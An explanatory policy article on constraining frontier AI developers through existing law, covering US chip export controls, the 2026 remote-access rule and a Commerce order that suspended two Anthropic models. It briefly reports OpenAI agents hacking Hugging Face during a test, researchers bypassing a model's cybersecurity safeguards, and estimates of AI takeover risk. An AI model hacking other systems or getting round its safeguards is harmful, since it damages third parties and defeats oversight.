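# Governing frontier AI without new legislation

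## What governing AI without new statutes means

Governing AI without new statutes means using existing laws and private contracts to constrain the companies that build AI systems. Much of the debate on AI regulation concerns new statutes, such as a licensing scheme for powerful models, but officials, courts and companies have already used law that predates the technology to constrain AI developers. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department shut down two of the AI company Anthropic's models through what the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described as an awkward use of an export law.

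A lever here means any way of constraining AI developers that needs no new statute. Levers include export controls, government purchasing rules, private lawsuits, technical standards, the powers of consumer protection agencies, state attorneys general and data protection authorities, and the terms on which insurers and cloud companies do business. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time. How much levers can constrain these companies bears on a wider dispute over whether AI governance is worth the effort.

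### The argument from gridlock

The sceptical case begins with the limitations of legislatures. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Congress as a Non-Actor in Tech Policy* (2020), Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, argued that technology changes faster than lawmakers can follow, which policy scholars call the pacing problem. He argued that Congress makes this worse because members have few technical staff, the parties no longer cooperate as they did on the telecommunications laws of the 1990s, and technology bills wait behind taxes, defence and the budget. For several years Thierer had bet friends that Congress would not pass a national framework for driverless cars, a far less contentious subject than privacy, and he had won every session. He offered the same bet on a big AI bill, and put the odds of comprehensive bipartisan technology legislation at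 "approaching zero".

Events in 2026 mostly bore him out. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, and in September the heads of several AI firms called for slower development. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House had one week left to act before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared a House committee in July and none had reached the floor. Drafting, however, had become quick. Representatives Jay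 Obernolte and Lori Trahan took seven weeks to go from a 269-page discussion draft to introducing a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, and a commentator on the forum LessWrong titled a post about it *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Sceptics also point to lobbying. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. Anthropic presents itself as the industry's safety-minded company, so less willing competitors might ask for even weaker rules. But companies sometimes propose stricter rules too. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams) reports that six weeks after the draft appeared,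 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would let the government block models it deemed unsafe.

The sceptic therefore concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the danger from AI should work on technical safety research, because model generations last months and statutes take years. It is hard to tell how many AI safety researchers agree. Many of them write on LessWrong, where the post *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* criticised the site for barely addressing governance and outreach. One reader replied that about 15% of submissions already did.

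The conclusion holds only if political action is very unlikely to succeed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked possible responses to AI by the political will they require. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little institutional support. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, another forum post, cites his tentative estimates of the risk that AI systems take over: about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's guesses, and nobody can check them. If they are right, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by nearly 0.4 of a percentage point. A sceptic who accepts anything like those numbers has to believe that political action is close to impossible,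 and the main evidence offered for that is gridlock in Congress.

### New statutes and old law

Thierer does not share the sceptic's conclusion. He wrote that he had stopped watching Congress because the real action had moved to federal agencies, the states, the courts and "soft law", meaning guidance, industry standards and similar arrangements that lack the full force of law. *Governing Emerging Technology* (Thierer, 2022) called soft law and decentralised governance the "second-best option". A gridlocked Congress therefore makes governance futile only if governance means new statutes.

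The political scientist Sarah Kreps disputes that premise in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* (2024). She argues that Congress rarely writes new law for a new technology and usually does not need to. Nuclear weapons were an exception because no existing law fitted them, so Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. For generative AI, courts are working out what developers may copy under the Copyright Act of 1976. Pressure can also come from outside government. In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, a feature that told users' friends what those users had bought on other websites. After a petition, an advertiser revolt and a class action, Facebook closed the feature and paid $9.5 million into a privacy foundation.

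Most of Kreps's evidence comes from consumer technology, and she concedes that AI has no threshold as clear as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons at which regulators would know to step in. She leaves open whether existing law can handle a model that is dangerous before any consumer uses it.

Most of these levers still rest on existing law. Congress passed the export control, procurement and consumer protection statutes long ago, as European lawmakers did with data protection law, and American courts largely developed tort law, under which people sue for injuries. Thierer's testimony to a House committee adds civil rights law and product recalls to the list. These laws still have their original limits. Export officials can act only on exports, procurement officers can influence only companies that want to sell to the government, and tort plaintiffs must have suffered an injury.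 Private levers rest on contract. An insurer can write a policy that excludes losses from AI, and a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks its terms. Agencies may not act faster than Congress. Scholars at Georgetown Law (2025) argue that regulators have lost much of their ability to make and carry out policy for digital systems.

### What existing American law can reach

While President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed existing federal powers in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It assessed whether the executive branch could use them to track and license both AI hardware and the creation of frontier models, and to license the models' release. The institute concluded that existing powers were not enough to build the whole regime, that doing so would almost certainly require new legislation, and that presidents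 should not normally create such a regime by decree.

Five authorities looked promising for parts of the job. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president collect information from companies for national defence, and Biden's order used it to make developers report on training, security and safety tests. The act also gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the president has approved, which could include an agreement to pause or pace training. Export regulations let the Commerce Department require licences for sending chips, software and know-how abroad. Using them to stop a developer publishing a model might conflict with the First Amendment, under which courts in the 1990s struck down export limits on publishing encryption software. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers dealings with foreign parties once the president has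 declared an emergency. Safety conditions in federal contracts would probably survive in court, but a company could avoid them by giving up government business.

The institute's remaining candidate was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. In data security cases, the FTC has won settlements that impose security practices and outside audits, and several have required companies to delete models developed with illegally collected data. The institute thought the same approach could serve as a stopgap for AI safety, but noted that the FTC had shown little interest in the role and that consumer protection law is poorly suited to weapons risks.

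Some powers further down the list are less conventional. The Communications Act of 1934 might, on a bold reading, let a president close data centres in an emergency, because it covers devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids. No president has used that clause. The institute deliberately included a wide range of ideas and warned that some of these would face serious legal challenges. Even together, the powers leave gaps. For example, Congress would still have to legislate to require every frontier developer to obtain a licence before it trains or releases a model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its reporting duty, which was the boldest use of old law in the survey.

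### Legislation in December 2026

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills when the new Congress meets in January. The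 November midterms gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, so if it became law in January 2027, it would not fully bind developers until mid-2028.

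Other legislatures have already acted. California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*, a law firm's briefing. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, though the supporting technical standards have come slowly. The state laws mainly require disclosure, reporting and audits, which fall well short of a power to block a model, but California's covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in their home state. Congress also looks less likely than before to override such laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties in several areas, but none of the three current bills would displace stronger state law. The sceptical argument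 therefore generalises from the US Congress, which is unusually gridlocked.

### Rules, orders and injunctions

A measure's legal form strongly affects how quickly it binds a company. In rulemaking, an agency writes a general rule for everyone in some category, such as exporters of a type of chip. An American agency normally publishes a draft, invites public comments, considers them and issues a final version, which takes effect at least 30 days later. This can take years. An agency with grounds to act quickly can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments.

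An agency order addresses a particular company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, can send a firm an "is-informed letter" telling it that a certain export needs a licence, effective immediately. Investigators can also use a milder instrument, the civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Orders save time because the agency deals with one recipient, but they do not bind that recipient's competitors.

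Courts can award money or issue an injunction, which orders a party to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks mounting fines. Since a trial may be years away, a judge can issue a preliminary injunction near the start of a case if the party asking for it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Developers can also ask for one to suspend an agency's order against them.

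### Four tests for a lever

Comparing an export order with a lawsuit or an insurance clause requires asking the same questions about each. One is how quickly it becomes binding. Speed here means the time from the event that prompted someone to act, such as a product launch or a security breach, to the day a developer first faces a consequence for refusing to comply. A press conference or the opening of an inquiry does not count as such a consequence.

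Compulsion covers what the developer must do and what happens if it refuses. Withdrawing a model is a much heavier burden than answering a letter. For scale, the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on emergency shutdowns, would set penalties of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

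A measure has frontier effect if it changes how frontier models are trained or released. A heavy fine over a company's handling of personal data does not meet this test if the next training run goes ahead on schedule. New statutes can also fail it. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover incidents outside structured testing, in systems that a company offers to others. But the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

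Durability is whether the constraint survives a lawsuit, a change of president, or a company's efforts to work around it. Statutes are the benchmark because repealing one takes another vote of the legislature. Acting faster often makes a constraint less durable. For example, an official who skips public comment may save months but gives the company an argument to use in court.

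## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

American export officials can issue rules without public comment at much less legal risk than most regulators. Since October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, has used that freedom to limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, and since 19 November 2026 it has also limited how much chip capacity they can rent abroad. Most of these rules took effect within weeks, but some, including the most ambitious, did not last long.

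### How BIS makes binding rules so fast

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of a defence bill. Section 1753 lets the executive branch regulate exports from the United States, onward shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1762 exempts BIS from the usual steps of rulemaking. BIS relied on this exemption, for example, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The section also exempts BIS from the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions in court. Companies can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

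The Bureau of Industry and Security has issued most of its major rules on chips as interim final rules. Wilfully violating them can bring up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the sale.

Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips, including those of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. BIS regulates these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. A controlled chip stays under that law after it is built into a foreign server (National Law Review, 2026).

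### From the first chip rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. In response, Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its best chips, left their computing power almost unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

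BIS closed that route a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the interconnect limit with a limit on performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS also extended licensing to 43 countries because Chinese buyers had been routing purchases through third countries. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, for example in Germany.

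BIS then tightened controls on the supply chain. A December 2024 rule extended them to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories that make and package chips for other companies.

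In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model consists of. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (Hughes Hubbard & Reed, 2025) compared the rule to wartime rationing. A group of close allies kept nearly unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries got none, and dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps on computing power.

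Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that older controls on China stayed in place, but BIS did not formally repeal the rule for another eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters could not be sure which parts of the older regime it had displaced. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences.

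### Reversals on the H20 and H200

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which rates about 2,400 TPP, compared with about 15,800 for its flagship at the time, the H100. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that H20 exports needed a licence, without publishing a rule. Nvidia had no grace period to fill existing orders and wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). BIS had imposed a binding control very quickly, but in July Nvidia said that the government had assured it of licences (Liberal.gr, citing CNBC), so the effective ban lasted about three months.

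In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory, and its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. Under it, BIS reviews licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming that it will deny them. BIS can approve a sale only if it does not divert factory capacity from American customers, the buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.

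On 30 September 2025 BIS extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to affiliates of the companies on it. Six weeks later, in November, it suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and late November 2026, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Reuters also reported that BIS had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

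The powers that let BIS impose export controls without Congress also let a president withdraw or relax them. The government withdrew these measures in response to pressure from industry and allies, or relaxed them while it negotiated with China. Courts did not strike down any of them.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around the limits on buying chips by renting them. A company in Shanghai could not import an H100, but a data centre in Malaysia could, and could then rent it to the Shanghai company over the internet. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In 2025 it began warning that training models for Chinese companies could raise weapons concerns, but this left ordinary commercial rental largely unaffected.

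*US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close the gap, in January 2026. The bill never became law, and BIS instead announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, which took effect on 19 November. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to publish this about its own rule, and it suggests a disagreement inside the government. Four days is very fast for a 132-page regulation to take effect, but the rule was a slow response to the problem, since Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips for years.

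The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers advanced chips and servers sent to data centres anywhere in the world. The sender needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

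The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later rents that much capacity to one, the change of use counts as a transfer and needs a licence, even if the current owner was not involved in the original import. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centres. Compute that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products or videos, is exempt if the exporter reports it. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify.

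#### How much computing power the threshold allows

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations of half the length, so the rating stays the same. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

TechCrunch estimated that about 750 chips would reach the remote-access threshold, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nvidia's newer B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for small orders exported without a licence was more than twice as high.

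DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Each has roughly the computing power of an H100, so the cluster came to about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. But the limit applies to capacity at any one time, not to total computation. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 750 chips could supply in a little over five months. The rule would therefore have delayed V3 by about three months, not prevented it. The limit is much more restrictive for current frontier models, which need far more computation.

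BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources or workloads through a network, so splitting work between sites does not automatically help. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but training one model across them would require linking their sites. Running finished models on separate clusters would be easier.

#### Customer checks

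An exporter must obtain records of the foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre will not or cannot provide them, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that exporters must tell buyers that a later change of use may need authorisation.

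The checks have to cover more than the immediate customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies when a data centre serves, for example, a Singaporean company that is training a model for a Chinese one. This is difficult for a chip exporter to check, because it may be two or three contracts away from the company doing the training. Exporters can get data centres to do the checking by refusing to supply those that keep poor records, so the rule probably depends on data centre operators wanting more chips.

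#### Existing contracts

Data centres that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies before publication have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027 if counted from 19 November. Those without one after that "face future export restrictions". BIS did not define "significant" here, but it appears to mean the 12 million threshold. Katten also found that the regulation exempts recommender systems, but the introduction to the rule suggests that their operators need a licence after the 90 days.

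BIS also stated that an existing rule had always required a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or rented more than half of a data centre's capacity, and it told companies in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

The scheme's legal authority is open to question too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. A foreign data centre operator could therefore argue that the 2018 act covers goods, software and technology, but not a service that one foreign company sells to another. BIS would answer that it is regulating the use of American chips, as it has long done. The limits on judicial review make such a case harder to bring,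 but courts may still hear a claim that BIS exceeded its statutory authority.

#### The newly licensed countries

Advanced chips now also need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers chips sent there too likely to end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the product, its TPP, the quantity and everyone involved. BIS reviews other applications case by case and can add more countries.

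Most law firms name only the five countries above as new licensing destinations, but Holland & Knight also includes the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS's July 2026 rule largely settles the question. It moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, which would normally have ended chip licensing there, but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips. The exceptions are Emirati government agencies, two approved Emirati AI companies, and listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again.

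According to A&O Shearman, the November rule kept that arrangement, with a presumption that BIS will approve applications. So an unlisted company in the UAE needs a licence, as it did before November, but is more likely to get one than a similar company in Malaysia. The confusion probably arose because in July BIS changed the regulation's text only for less powerful chips and explained its policy on the most powerful ones in the introduction.

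### Evidence on Chinese computing power

The evidence on the controls' effect is indirect, because nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like without them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the best public count of large AI computers. It covers 500 systems identified from public sources, with about 75% of their computing power in the United States and about 15% in China. However, the dataset includes perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their systems. It also classifies systems by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that serves Chinese customers does not count as Chinese.

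Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for dozens of clusters the size of DeepSeek's.

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had little to gain from admitting this, so his statement is more persuasive than an American official's assurance that the policy works. A few months later, despite the shortage of chips, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones. It had trained the model on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell.

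The gap between the best American and Chinese models remains fairly small. In November 2026 a group of senators cited estimates that Chinese frontier AI was six to nine months behind (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). That figure depends on the tests used, and a lead of that size does not by itself show that the controls work, because American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have spent far more on data centres since. Four years of controls may have modestly delayed Chinese developers, but they have plainly not kept them out of frontier AI.

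### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been the best-known critic of the controls. At a trade show in Taiwan in May 2025, he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% under Biden, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He argued that Chinese companies that could not buy from Nvidia bought from local suppliers, which gave those suppliers the revenue and experience to improve. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* also quotes him as saying that the controls gave Chinese firms government support. His argument implies that the controls delay China only briefly and leave the United States with a permanent competitor.

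Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, since he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026. His market share figure shows that Nvidia lost customers, but not that Chinese substitutes were as good or as plentiful. The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and had set up a national fund for the industry in 2014. When the US government allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies not to use them. It is therefore doubtful that more American exports would have led the Chinese government to give up on domestic production.

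Defenders of the controls also point to the limits on chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies can design a competitive processor, but they need factories and high-bandwidth memory to make it in large numbers. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate came from the agency whose policy it supported, and Huawei's output may have grown since.

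The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. Huang's argument works best against a ban on weaker chips such as the H20, which Chinese companies can replace fairly easily. It works much less well against the limits on equipment. Those limits might also encourage China to develop its own machines, but that takes many years, and AI developers care a great deal about the next few.

### Megaspeed

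BIS can write a rule in days, but enforcing one has taken much longer. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The company says it complies with American export controls.

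The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. China calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had still not blacklisted Megaspeed. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang the same day. Alibaba called the listing of its subsidiary erroneous and denied that it had ever diverted restricted chips, according to a Reuters report, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

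None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Whatever investigators find, the delay is embarrassing for BIS, because Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, seventeen months before BIS cut the company off. House Democrats are now looking into whether Nvidia influenced how the Commerce Department handled the case.

Even the blacklisting of Megaspeed left room for dispute about which goods it covered. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the usual footnote extending a listing to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. BIS replied that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

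### No safety duties for American developers

Chip controls affect frontier development more directly than most policy tools, because computing power is one of its main inputs. They apply to Nvidia, cloud companies and foreign data centres, and can make it slower or more expensive for a Chinese developer to train a large model. But they impose no safety duties on American developers. Under the controls, OpenAI or Anthropic can install as many chips as it can afford in a Texas data centre and train a model there without testing it, reporting on it or telling BIS. For Chinese developers, the rules require a licence but no safety measures.

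The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was the only part of the chip regime that applied directly to trained models. It governed who could obtain a model's weights but did not require the model to be safe. BIS repealed the control in November 2026. The Commerce Department had used other export powers against Anthropic's models in June of that year.

The controls could still help with safety indirectly. A longer lead over Chinese competitors would make it easier for American companies to slow down and test their systems. No export rule requires them to use the lead that way, and a company that sees its American rivals as the main competition may still feel that it can't slow down.

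## The export order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law for the first time to restrict AI models themselves. Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest and most capable models three days after launching them, and the restrictions lasted eighteen days. The order was quick and severe, but its legal basis was doubtful, and Commerce published no standard for when it might issue another.

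### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of that skill. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations for defensive security work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval to launch.

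At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and kept its other models running.

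Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, Politico reported that officials had told Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified the bypass. Semafor, relying on one source, reported a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic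 says nobody in government raised this with it.

Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the flaws it exposed minor, already known and discoverable with other public models. It added that no developer can yet make a model immune to such techniques, so applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its own view.

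On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

### How a nationality rule became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice BIS also sends to chip exporters. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to send an is-informed letter. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

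Most export rules concern things that leave the country, but the law also recognises deemed exports. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. A chipmaker can manage the rule by checking its engineers' status before they see a design.

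Anthropic could not do this for the general public. By its own account, it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston is also a foreign person. Many requests also reached the model through other companies' software, and the National Law Review (2026) points out that those companies might have had to work out whether foreign employees or contractors were using the model indirectly through internal tools and automated agents. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach, so Anthropic shut out everyone, including Americans.

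The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein observed that this kind of restriction could prevent some of the researchers needed to fix a model from accessing it. If the order had lasted, it might have slowed Anthropic's research, although the company was still allowed to train new models.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports. BIS can use it when there is an unacceptable risk that the exports will reach military intelligence users in countries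 including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the order well. The regulation covers a short list of countries, yet Lutnick restricted Canadian and Japanese users along with everyone else. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the government some factual basis for its concern, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the statutory power before.

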